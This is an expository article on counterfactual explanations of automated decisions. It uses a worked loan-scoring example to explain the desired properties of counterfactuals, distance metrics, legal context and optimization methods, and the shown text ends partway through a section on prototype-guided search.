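# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: how they are generated and how their goals conflict

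## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is it meant to do?

A counterfactual explanation states how the data about a person would have had to differ for an automated system to reach another decision about them. Lenders, insurers and employers use statistical models to score applicants, and an applicant they turn down may want to know what the decision depended on. For example, the explanation might be "With an income of 36,000 instead of 30,000, the lender would have approved the loan." Researchers use the word *counterfactual* for this sentence and also for the altered data, meaning a version of the person's input that receives a different, desired decision from the same model. They call the original input the *query point*. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision switches.

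A popular alternative to counterfactual explanations is to list feature importances, the weights that methods such as SHAP and LIME give each input according to how much it contributed to the model's output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a credit denial in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. From these weights, the applicant cannot tell whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether both had to change, or whether the loan would have been denied even if both had changed.

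### A loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula simple enough to work through by hand, with income and debt in thousands:

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.10 \times \text{debt} - 0.15 \times \text{recent credit applications}$$

The lender approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 4 recent credit applications. Her score is 1.50 − 1.20 − 0.60 = −0.30, so the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would have raised her score to exactly 0.

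| Change | New score | Size of the change | Relative to her present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 36 | 1.80 − 1.20 − 0.60 = 0 | 6 | 20% |
| Debt from 12 to 9 | 1.50 − 0.90 − 0.60 = 0 | 3 | 25% |
| Applications from 4 to 2 | 1.50 − 1.20 − 0.30 = 0 | 2 | 50% |

All three counterfactuals are true. Most methods for computing counterfactuals aim at some mixture of the properties people want from them, so it helps to name those properties before asking which counterfactual the lender should give her.

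A counterfactual explanation must at least be *valid*, meaning that the altered input receives the desired decision. An income of 35 would have given a score of −0.05, so "earn 5,000 more" is invalid advice, even though it comes close to changing the decision.

*Proximity* means that the total change is small under a chosen distance, and the choice of distance affects which change counts as smallest. By the raw numbers in the table, cutting applications is the smallest change and raising income the largest. Relative to her present values, the order is reversed. The lender's formula doesn't determine which measure is the right one.

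*Sparsity* measures how few features change. Each of the three answers in the table changes only one feature, but other answers change more. For example, an income of 31, a debt of 11 and 3 applications give a score of 1.55 − 1.10 − 0.45 = 0, which is also an approval. The changes sum to 3, the same as for the answer that only reduces debt, and no feature moves by more than one unit, but the applicant has to change three things instead of one. A search that minimises distance can easily return an answer like this, depending on how it measures distance.

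An altered input should also look like a case that could occur, a property called *plausibility*. Researchers usually judge plausibility against the model's training data, and they call the region of the input space where real cases lie the *data manifold*. Suppose another applicant has the same debt and the same 4 applications but an income of only 10. Changing her debt alone would get her approved only if the debt fell to −1 thousand, which is impossible. Values that are each possible can also be implausible together, such as an age of 20 and fifteen years of employment.

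*Actionability* concerns whether the particular person could make the change. The third row of the table is plausible, because plenty of real applicants have made only 2 recent applications, but she cannot undo two applications she has already sent. She can only wait until they no longer count as recent. Nobody can ever choose a lower age or a different place of birth, so a method that respects actionability does not change such features.

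*Diversity* is how much the counterfactuals offered to one person differ from each other. The three rows of the table are diverse, since someone with no prospect of a raise may still be able to pay off 3,000. Incomes of 36, 36.5 and 37 are also valid counterfactuals, but she would learn almost nothing from the second and third.

A last property is *robustness*: a counterfactual should stay valid, or stay much the same, when the input or the model changes slightly. All three rows of the table put the applicant exactly on the decision boundary, so a small change can invalidate them. If the lender raises the threshold from 0 to 0.05, an income of 36 no longer suffices and she needs 37. A counterfactual with some margin would have remained valid, but it would have required a larger change from her.

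Validity and sparsity rule out none of the three single changes, and proximity ranks them in one order or the reverse, depending on the scale. The definition used by Fernández-Loría and colleagues also requires an explanation to be *irreducible*, meaning that no smaller part of the change would have flipped the decision by itself. This removes padded answers, such as an income of 36 together with a debt of 9, but it does not choose among the rest. Even changing all three features by one unit passes, since any two of those changes without the third leave the applicant below 0. They therefore treat ranking explanations as a separate problem, to be solved with criteria that depend on the context. For the loan, such a criterion might be how long each change would take the applicant or what it would cost, neither of which is in the lender's formula.

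### Origins and aims

The idea was first applied to data-driven systems in text classification. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) wanted to explain why a model had labelled a web page as objectionable, a label used to keep advertisements off the page. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. Their concern was largely commercial. Managers hesitated to deploy a model that might block harmless pages without anyone being able to say why, customer-facing staff had to justify particular decisions, and developers needed to see why the model made mistakes.

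Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to decisions about people, from the perspective of the person affected. In their standard example, someone with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan that they would have been offered with an income of £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. An ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and they treat finding it as an optimization problem that a computer can solve for many common kinds of model. They warn that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, because helpfulness depends on whether the person can alter the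 variable and how likely the change is in real life, so they often prefer to give several different counterfactuals.

Wachter and colleagues assign three aims to an explanation. It should help the person understand why the system reached the decision, give her grounds to contest an adverse one, and show what she could change to get the result she wants in future. These aims call for different counterfactuals. If the loan applicant wants to reapply, the answer about debt may be useful and the answer about past applications nearly worthless. If she wants to contest the refusal, the answer about past applications may be the useful one, for example if she made only 2 applications and the lender's file wrongly lists 4. Wachter and colleagues stress this use because a person who does not know which data mattered might have to check a whole file for errors. Actionability is therefore a requirement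 of the third aim but can get in the way of the second.

Counterfactuals can also be informative when they alter features that nobody can change. Wachter and colleagues observe that when the closest counterfactual alters a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, which may be a sign of discrimination. A method that held race fixed to keep its explanations actionable would hide this. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual shows only some of the factors on which a decision depends. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

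Wachter and colleagues name four obstacles to explaining the model itself rather than only the inputs that would have changed the decision. First, in their reading, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. Second, any such right would cover only decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Third, the workings of a complex model are hard to convey, and a layperson may get little out of them; even the small neural network they trained for one of their experiments had 941 weights. Fourth, companies have reasons to keep their models private, including trade secrets, the privacy of other people in the data, and the fear that applicants will game the system. A counterfactual avoids most of these obstacles, because an applicant can use the sentence "with a debt of 9,000 you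 would have been approved" without knowing anything about the formula. Counterfactuals can still reveal something about the model, though. Anyone who collected the three rows of the table and knew that the scoring was linear could work out that a thousand of debt weighs twice as much as a thousand of income.

The law has since moved closer to what Wachter and colleagues recommended. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and in 2017 they took this to require only a general overview, not an account of the individual case. The EU's Court of Justice read it more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and the assessor, pleading trade secrecy, had given her information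 that made her credit standing look very good. The Court held that Article 15 gives her a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula or a description of every computational step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this kind, the Court added, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court presented it as one acceptable form, not a duty, and did not specify which variation a company should pick if several would do. The Court said the right exists to let people express their view and contest the decision, which matches the second of the three aims much better than the third. A company that believes the explanation would reveal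 trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

### Changes to inputs and changes in the world

A counterfactual describes what a model does with altered data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call this causal in a narrow sense, because anyone who can run the system can change an input, watch the output, and so establish that the input drove the decision. The experiment gives no information about causes outside the system. The lender's formula gives higher scores for fewer credit applications, so the applicant's score would rise if the file showed 2 instead of 4. But the counterfactual doesn't show whether people who apply less often become more likely to repay.

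Wachter and colleagues reach the same position from philosophy. Some philosophers of knowledge test a belief by asking whether the person would still hold it if the facts were different. Wachter and colleagues borrow this form for explanations: if *q* were false, *S* would not believe *p*. This describes only what *S* believes. In their example, a man trusts someone for being a Capricorn. "If you had been born in June, he would not have trusted you" correctly explains his trust, whether or not astrology is true. In the same way, a counterfactual can correctly explain a score that rests on a spurious pattern in the data.

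For an applicant who treats the explanation as advice, the gap matters most when changing one variable also changes others, because the definition holds all other variables constant. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 36, but it is across town and she has to borrow 4 to buy a car. Her income now matches the counterfactual, but her debt has risen to 16 and she has made a fifth credit application. Her score is therefore 1.80 − 1.60 − 0.75 = −0.55, and the lender refuses her by a wider margin than before. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such unforeseen dependencies can undermine a counterfactual as a guide to future behaviour. Part of their answer is that a counterfactual can change several variables at once, so that a new income comes with the new career that would produce it. That requires someone to know how the variables affect one another, which is the causal knowledge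 their definition was designed to do without. They also make the advice conditional on the model staying much the same until she reapplies, or on the lender agreeing to judge her by the old one.

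## How is the size of a change measured when features differ in kind?

Most methods look for the smallest change that flips the decision, so they need a distance function to express the size of a change as a single number. The function has to combine changes in amounts of money and numbers of credit applications with switches between categories, such as from renting to owning.

### Distances for numerical features

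Let $x$ be the query point, $x'$ the altered input, $p$ the number of features and $\Delta_j = x'_j - x_j$ the change in feature $j$. The three basic distances are

$$L_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_j \neq 0], \qquad L_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\Delta_j|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p} \Delta_j^2}.$$

L0 counts the changed features, so changing only income counts the same whether the new value is 36 or 360. L1 adds up the sizes of the individual changes. L2 is the straight-line distance, and because it squares each change, several small changes count for less than one large change with the same total.

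L1 and L2 depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in single units instead of thousands, a raise of 6 would become a raise of 6,000 and count as a much larger change. Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had an entrance exam score of 30.5 and an earlier grade average of 3.3. With unscaled L2, the search raised the exam score only to 30.7 but the grade average to 3.7, because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changes in them add little to the distance. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the answer became an exam score of 33.0 with the grade average unchanged.

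Their preferred scale is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a feature's values from their own median:

$$\text{MAD}_j = \operatorname{median}_i \left| x_{ij} - \operatorname{median}_l(x_{lj}) \right|, \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{|\Delta_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}.$$

If five applicants have incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 500, the median is 30. The distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 470, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. The extreme size of the highest income doesn't affect the MAD, but it raises the standard deviation to about 189. MAD-weighted L1 therefore treats a change as small if it is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

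Suppose the lender's data have MADs of 10 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for recent applications. The table gives the size of each change to a single feature that brings the applicant's score to 0, and of the change that does so with the smallest L2 distance in MAD units.

| Change | L0 | L1, raw units | L1, MAD units | L2, MAD units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +6 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Debt −3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
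| Applications −2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Income +3.47, debt −1.11, applications −0.10 | 3 | 4.68 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Scaling by MAD reverses the raw order, so L1 is lowest for the raise and highest for two fewer applications. L2 in MAD units is lowest for a mixture of all three changes, which she could not carry out because it includes a reduction of a tenth of an application.

L1 and L2 differ in how the distance grows as a feature changes. Raising income by one MAD adds 0.5 to her score, reducing debt by one MAD adds 0.4, and reducing applications by one MAD adds 0.15. Under L1, each MAD of change adds the same amount to the distance, so the plan with the smallest distance puts the whole change into income, which raises her score most per MAD. Under L2, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing to the distance and later steps add more and more, so the plan with the smallest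 distance changes every feature that affects the score, in proportion to its gain per MAD (0.5 to 0.4 to 0.15).

However, L1 doesn't guarantee that only one feature changes. If her employer could raise her income to 34 at most, the smallest change under L1 would be to raise it to 34 and reduce her debt by 1. A curved decision boundary can also make the smallest change involve more than one feature. Wachter and colleagues used MAD-weighted L1 on a model of diabetes risk and reported counterfactuals for three patients. Two changed only the insulin level, and the third changed insulin and glucose.

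L1 and L2 also treat each feature as if it varied independently of the others. The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data to take account of features that move together:

$$d_M(x, x') = \sqrt{(x'-x)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x'-x)}.$$

Suppose that people with higher incomes tend to have larger debts, with a correlation of 0.6. Raising income and debt by one standard deviation each then gives a distance of 1.12. Raising income alone gives 1.25, and raising income while cutting debt gives 2.24. Changes that follow the pattern in the data therefore count as smaller, which makes this distance roughly similar to the density-based measures of realism. It also works against sparsity, since changing two correlated features can give a smaller distance than changing one. The measure suits the loan applicant poorly, because the combination that would help her most,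 higher income and lower debt, counts as a large change.

### Making a counterfactual sparser afterwards

L0 measures sparsity directly, but a feature's contribution to it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature changes at all, so a method that searches in small steps can't use it to choose the next step. DiCE, a widely used method introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), therefore leaves sparsity out of its search objective and makes the counterfactuals sparser after the search has found them.

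The usual modification is to restore features to their original values, one at a time, and keep each restoration that leaves the decision favourable. Suppose a search returns an income of 36, a debt of 10 and 3 applications, which gives a score of 1.80 − 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.35. Putting the applications back to 4 lowers the score to 0.20, and putting the debt back to 12 lowers it to exactly 0. A score of 0 is still favourable, so the higher income is the only change left.

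The result depends on the order in which the procedure restores features. If it restores income first, the score falls to 0.05, and restoring either of the other features would then push it below 0. The result is a debt of 10 with 3 applications, which is irreducible in the sense of Fernández-Loría and colleagues but changes two features when changing one would be enough. The procedure also needs a starting point some way past the approval boundary. The L2 answer in the table is exactly on the boundary, so undoing even its change of a tenth of an application leaves the applicant just short of approval.

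Software packages also report sparsity in opposite directions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) defines it as the share of features left unchanged, so higher values are better, whereas a lower L0 count is better.

### Categories, ranks and mixed data

Numerical scales do not cover a feature such as housing. The Gower distance handles both kinds. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, the description of a software package for the R language, give it as

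$$d_G(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases} |\Delta_j| / R_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is numerical} \\ \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j] & \text{if feature } j \text{ is categorical,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_j$ is the gap between the largest and smallest value in the data. The result lies between 0 and 1 for values within those ranges. A numerical change is small if it covers little of the full range, and every change of category costs the maximum. If incomes in the data span 200, a move from renting to owning costs as much as a raise of 200, and over thirty times as much as the applicant's raise of 6. A single very rich person in the data makes every raise cheaper still.

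The What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, uses a variant that Dandl and colleagues describe. It divides each numerical change by the feature's standard deviation and measures a change of category by the probability that two random people share the same value for that feature. If 90% of people rent and 10% own, switching counts as 0.82, and if the split is even it counts as 0.5. Mothilal and colleagues object that such frequencies are a poor guide to difficulty, since a new degree is hard to obtain however many people in the data have one. DiCE therefore counts any change of category as 1.

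Several practical details can distort a distance without anyone noticing:

- **A MAD of zero.** If more than half of all applicants have no recent credit applications, the median is 0, the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny constant makes that feature almost impossible to change, while replacing it with 1 makes it fairly cheap. TrustyAI weights L1 by the *mean* absolute deviation, which it also abbreviates to MAD. That is zero only when everyone has the same value. For ten applicants with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 applications, the median version is 0 and the mean version is 1.2.
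- **One-hot encoding.** Many models store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, one column per option. Moving from renting to owning turns one column off and another on, so L0 and L1 both count 2 for one change. If the developer drops the column for renting as redundant, the same move counts 1, but moving from owning to living with family still counts 2. Computing the distance on the original categories avoids this.
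- **Impossible values.** Wachter and colleagues' first search gave the law student a race of −0.65 on a variable coded 0 or 1. They then fixed the variable at 0 and at 1 in separate runs and kept the closer answer. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, report that other methods add a penalty for invalid codes or map categories onto an ordered scale.
- **Ranked features.** Education levels have an order. Treated as plain categories, a step from school to a bachelor's degree costs the same as a step from school to a doctorate. Numbered 0 to 4, they acquire equal gaps that nobody has measured.

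A more general difficulty is how to weight numerical changes against categorical ones. DiCE averages the MAD-scaled changes over the numerical features and, separately, the 0/1 changes over the categorical ones. With three numerical features and one categorical feature, the applicant's raise contributes 0.6/3 = 0.2 and a change of housing contributes 1. If the lender's form had ten categorical features, the change of housing would contribute only 0.1, less than the raise, although neither change would be any easier for her.

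One option is to report the two parts separately, as *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does with L0 for categorical features and L1 for standardised numerical features. This can also reveal differences that a single score would hide. In *DiCoFlex* (2025), a sparsity-oriented version of the method changed continuous features least often in three of five cases, but it changed more categorical features than the rival methods DiCE and CCHVAE.

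### Percentiles as a measure of effort

A raise from 30 to 36 may take a person past many others, while a raise from 300 to 306 takes them past almost nobody. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure changes by this kind of movement. Let $Q_j(v)$ be the share of the population whose value for feature $j$ is at most $v$. They propose two costs, here with the second written so that it is never negative:

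$$\text{cost}_{\max} = \max_j \left| Q_j(x'_j) - Q_j(x_j) \right|, \qquad \text{cost}_{\log} = \sum_j \left| \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x'_j)}{1 - Q_j(x_j)} \right|.$$

Neither cost depends on the features' units, so neither needs a scaling constant. The logarithmic version assigns a higher cost to the same percentile gain near the top. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a cost of 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69. For features that should fall, such as debt, the formula works backwards unless percentiles are counted from the other end.

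The maximum version suits audits of a whole model. If the smallest change that would reverse a decision has a size of 0.25, the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and a second on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35, then set both to approve 10% of applicants. For young adults, the smallest change that would reverse a refusal had a median size of 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The maximum is less suited to choosing an explanation for one person because it ignores every shift except the largest, so it doesn't penalize a plan that moves all the other features by nearly as much.

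By default, both cost functions treat a shift of one percentile as equally hard in every feature. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert in the field could set the relative difficulties instead.

### Sparsity per decision

A model may use twenty features and still make most of its decisions on one or two. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). SEV compares a person with a *reference*, a typical member of the group that receives the other decision. SEV⁻, the version closest to a counterfactual, is the smallest number of the person's features that one must set to the reference's values to flip the decision. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ combinations of original and reference values, and the search tries single features, then pairs, and so on. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the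 person's values that one must give to the reference for it to receive the person's decision.

Suppose the typical approved applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 10 and 3 recent applications. Changing any one of our applicant's values to match leaves her score below 0, but changing both income and debt raises it to 1.75 − 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.15, so her SEV⁻ is 2. If the typical approved income were 40, changing her income alone would be enough and her SEV⁻ would be 1, although neither she nor the formula has changed. The second explanation changes fewer features but requires a raise of 10 when 6 would be enough.

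On a German credit data set, Sun and colleagues found average SEV⁻ values between 1.29 and 1.74 for four kinds of model, three of which used up to all 20 features. They also compared SEV⁻ with DiCE on a model that predicts reoffending. For one defendant, DiCE changed the prediction to no reoffending by raising the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, while SEV⁻ did so by lowering the number of prior crimes from 2 to 1. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE answer nonsensical, and as advice it is. But it shows that the model can give a better prediction for more crimes, a defect that an auditor would want to know about. An explanation that only moves people towards a typical case is less likely to expose this defect.

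SEV can also exclude features that nobody can change. When Sun and colleagues held age and gender fixed in a linear model of reoffending, about a third of the decisions they were explaining could not be flipped. Retraining the model to make its decisions sparser cut that share to about 3%, while test accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024), addresses this dependence on the reference. It gives the example of a 21-year-old with a 3-year credit history who learns that a 15-year history would change the decision. Only one feature changes, but by a huge amount, and the result describes someone who began borrowing at age six. The paper's main remedy is to group the people who received the other decision into clusters and use the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference. This brings the explanation closer to the person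 but usually changes more features.

### Whose effort does the distance describe?

All of these measures take their scale from data about other people or from a convention. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that such a scale cannot show how hard a change is for the person who has to make it. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with 5,000 of income and a competitor's with 10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. In the loan example, the raise is the smallest change when the income MAD is 10. A second lender using the same formula, but with more uniform customers and an income MAD of 5, would compute a size of 1.2 for the raise and tell the applicant to pay off debt instead.

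Barocas and colleagues think the sensible measure would be the money, effort or time a change actually takes, which varies from person to person. Someone who needs credit now and can switch to a better-paid job should be told about income, while someone who would need six months of gruelling work to earn a raise may do better to wait six months, if the longer employment would also change the decision. The measure also depends on the purpose of the explanation, since someone who wants to contest a decision may most need to know about the features that are hardest to change.

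One reply is to let the person set the weights and limits. DiCE accepts weights for individual features, limits such as a maximum income, and a list of the features that may change. If the applicant halves the usual weight on debt because she expects a bonus, the weighted size of the debt change falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and paying off debt becomes the smallest change. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can spell out all the constraints that matter to them. A lender could try to fill the gaps by collecting information on an applicant's health, family and plans, but respecting her choices this way would invade her privacy. If the lender instead resolves the uncertainties itself, it can do so in its own interest.

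Another reply is to offer several options. Ustun and colleagues compute the smallest change for each combination of features and list the results in what they call a flipset. Dandl and colleagues argue that a set is more likely than a single answer to contain something that fits preferences the person has never stated. A list removes part of the problem. When only one feature changes, the smallest sufficient change is the same under L1, L2 or percentiles, so a lender that offers the applicant all three single changes needs no scale to compute them. It does need a scale to choose among combinations or shorten the list. A model with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, and no applicant will read them all. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender has its own reason to keep the list short, since enough explanations will reveal the model.

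## How does gradient-based optimization find a counterfactual?

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They compute the gradient, which lists how fast the network's error changes with each weight, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same procedure, but they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input.

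### The objective and the loop

Their method looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's output, $y'$ is the target output and $d$ is the distance from the query point. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance it is worth spending to reduce that penalty. Nobody can carry out the maximization literally, because any remaining gap would push $\lambda$ to infinity. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. They start from several random inputs and keep the best result, because a search can end in a *local minimum*, a point that no small step improves even though a better point exists elsewhere.

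Suppose the loan applicant's target score is 0 and the distance is MAD-weighted L1. Only her income changes, because income raises the score most per MAD. One MAD of income is 10 thousand. If her income rises by $u$ MADs, her score is $-0.3 + 0.5u$ and the objective is $\lambda(0.3 - 0.5u)^2 + u$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = 0.6 - 2/\lambda$, an income increase of $6 - 20/\lambda$ thousand.

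| λ | Raise | Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | −0.30 | refused |
| 10 | 4 | 34 | −0.10 | refused |
| 100 | 5.8 | 35.8 | −0.01 | refused |
| 1,000 | 5.98 | 35.98 | −0.001 | refused |

If λ is 3.33 or less, the best solution is to change nothing. As λ increases beyond that, the solution gets closer to the boundary but always stops short of it by exactly $1/\lambda$ in the score. Because the penalty squares the gap, closing the gap further reduces the penalty by less and less, while each extra thousand of income adds the same amount to the distance. Rounding 35.98 to 36 would hide the problem. In the diabetes experiment of Wachter and colleagues, the target was a risk score of 0.5, and all three published counterfactuals have a score of 0.51. Such a miss is harmless if the counterfactual only describes a score, but it could invalidate the counterfactual if a decision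 depended on the threshold.

### Reaching the boundary

One remedy is to aim past the threshold. With a target of 0.05, the raise becomes $7 - 20/\lambda$, which is enough once λ reaches 20. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes a practical version of the loop that starts at the original input with λ = 1, runs 1,000 steps, and doubles λ until the decision changes. In the loan example, the doubling would never end with a target of exactly 0, but with a target of 0.05 it would end at λ = 32 with a raise of about 6.4, slightly more than the applicant needs. Increasing λ further would bring the raise closer to 7, so a program should stop soon after the decision changes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) treats this stopping margin as a setting to tune, along with λ and the step size.

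Another remedy is to change the shape of the penalty. *ACE* (2025), a method that needs only the model's outputs, penalizes the absolute gap instead of its square. In the loan example, this gives the exact answer of 36 for any λ above 2, because the absolute gap falls at the same rate all the way to the boundary. *CF-OPT* (2024), which explains models whose output passes through a discrete optimization step, adds a term proportional to the unsquared gap and adjusts the term's weight during the search until the gap closes. For the loan, the weight would settle at 2, the number of MADs by which income must change to move the score one point.

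The third option is to drop the penalty and impose a hard constraint: minimize the distance subject to $f(x') \geq 0$. Russell, who helped develop the penalty method, argues for this in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019). A valid counterfactual must meet the target very precisely, so λ has to be large. The objective then forms a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary, which makes the search unstable. The loan example shows this with plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, measured in MADs. At λ = 10, the first step raises income by 2 and cuts debt by 0.56. As the gap closes, lowering debt reduces the penalty by less than it adds to the distance, and from the third step the debt drifts back towards 12. At λ = 100, the first step takes her income from 30 to 59, and the second takes it to −161. Smaller steps prevent this overshooting but slow the search.

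For a linear model and a weighted L1 distance, a standard solver solves the constrained problem and returns 36. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) also prefers the constrained form when the model's internals are available and the problem is convex, which means solvers can handle it efficiently. The constrained problem is much harder for large networks and tree ensembles, so researchers still use penalties for them.

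### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues' paper, as first posted in November 2017, describes the network that predicts law students' grades as having two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and 941 weights. But with three inputs (race, exam score and earlier grade average), two such layers give 521 weights and three give 941.

With unscaled L2, the search gave the four students in the paper's table race values of −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53. Clamping race to 0 or 1 removed these impossible values, but the counterfactuals were still not sensible, with one student's grade average rising from 3.3 to 4.4 and another's falling from 3.9 to 1.2. Scaling L2 by the standard deviation kept every grade average within 0.1 of its original value, and race stayed at about 0 for all four students, even without clamping.

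The version published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* changes this result. Its table shows five students and adds the MAD-weighted L1 distance. All four students in the first version's table had a race value of 0, but two of the five in the published table are Black, with a value of 1. For both, the closest counterfactual changes race as well as the exam score. One of them would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. Race therefore appeared unimportant in the first version because of which students the table showed. The published version also uses the MAD-weighted distance instead of plain L1 for the diabetes model, and gives that model 8 input variables instead of 10.

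### Pertinent negatives and the elastic net

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) ask the related question of what must be absent from an input for the model to classify it as it does. They borrow the term *pertinent negative* from medicine. A patient with a cough and fever but no chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia, and the missing chills are part of the reason for the diagnosis. In one of their images, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, and the pertinent negative is the absence of a short horizontal line at the top that would make it a 5.

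A pertinent negative is a counterfactual that may only add to the input. In the loan example, an approved applicant with a score of 0.20 would be refused after two more credit applications, so the absence of those two applications is a pertinent negative for the approval. Unlike the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, a pertinent negative does not have to lead to a desired decision, because the search accepts whichever other class is closest. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so methods for one also work for the other.

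Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$c \cdot \max\Bigl\{[\text{Pred}(x+\delta)]_{t} - \max_{i \neq t}\,[\text{Pred}(x+\delta)]_i,\; -\kappa\Bigr\} + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x+\delta - \text{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term compares the output for the original class $t$ with the highest output for any other class. It stops falling once another class leads by the margin κ. The two middle terms, an L1 and a squared L2 distance, form the *elastic net*. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild typical data. The autoencoder distorts inputs unlike its training data, and the term penalizes that distortion.

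The weight β controls how sparse the result is. These are the smallest changes that bring the loan applicant's score to 0 when the distance is an elastic net in MAD units:

| β | Income | Debt | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.58 | −1.10 | −0.07 |
| 1 | +4.15 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 5 | +6.00 | 0 | 0 |

Plain gradient descent would rarely produce the exact zeros in this table, because it steps back and forth across them. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore use FISTA, which takes a gradient step on the smooth terms and then shrinks every change by β, setting changes smaller than β to zero. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.60 becomes 0.50 and a change of 0.05 disappears. They multiply $c$ by ten whenever a run of 1,000 steps finds no change of class, and they return the valid point with the smallest elastic net among all those visited. This avoids the shortfall in the loan example, because the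 program checks the class directly instead of assuming that the minimum of the objective changes it.

They tested the method on a company's invoices, which a network had labelled as low, medium or high risk. Experts judged the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. There is no comparison for this figure because the other two methods tested, LIME and LRP, don't produce pertinent negatives. The result shows that experts found the explanations reasonable, but not that the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

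### Guiding the search with prototypes

An autoencoder trained on all the data can miss counterfactuals that are implausible for their new class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms may raise the valuation above that threshold. The altered house still resembles houses in general, but not houses worth more than £500,000, which also have more floor space.

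They therefore add a term that draws the input towards a *prototype* of the target class:

$$L_{\text{proto}} = \theta\,\lVert \text{ENC}(x+\delta) - \text{proto}_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{proto}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{ENC}(x_k^j).$$

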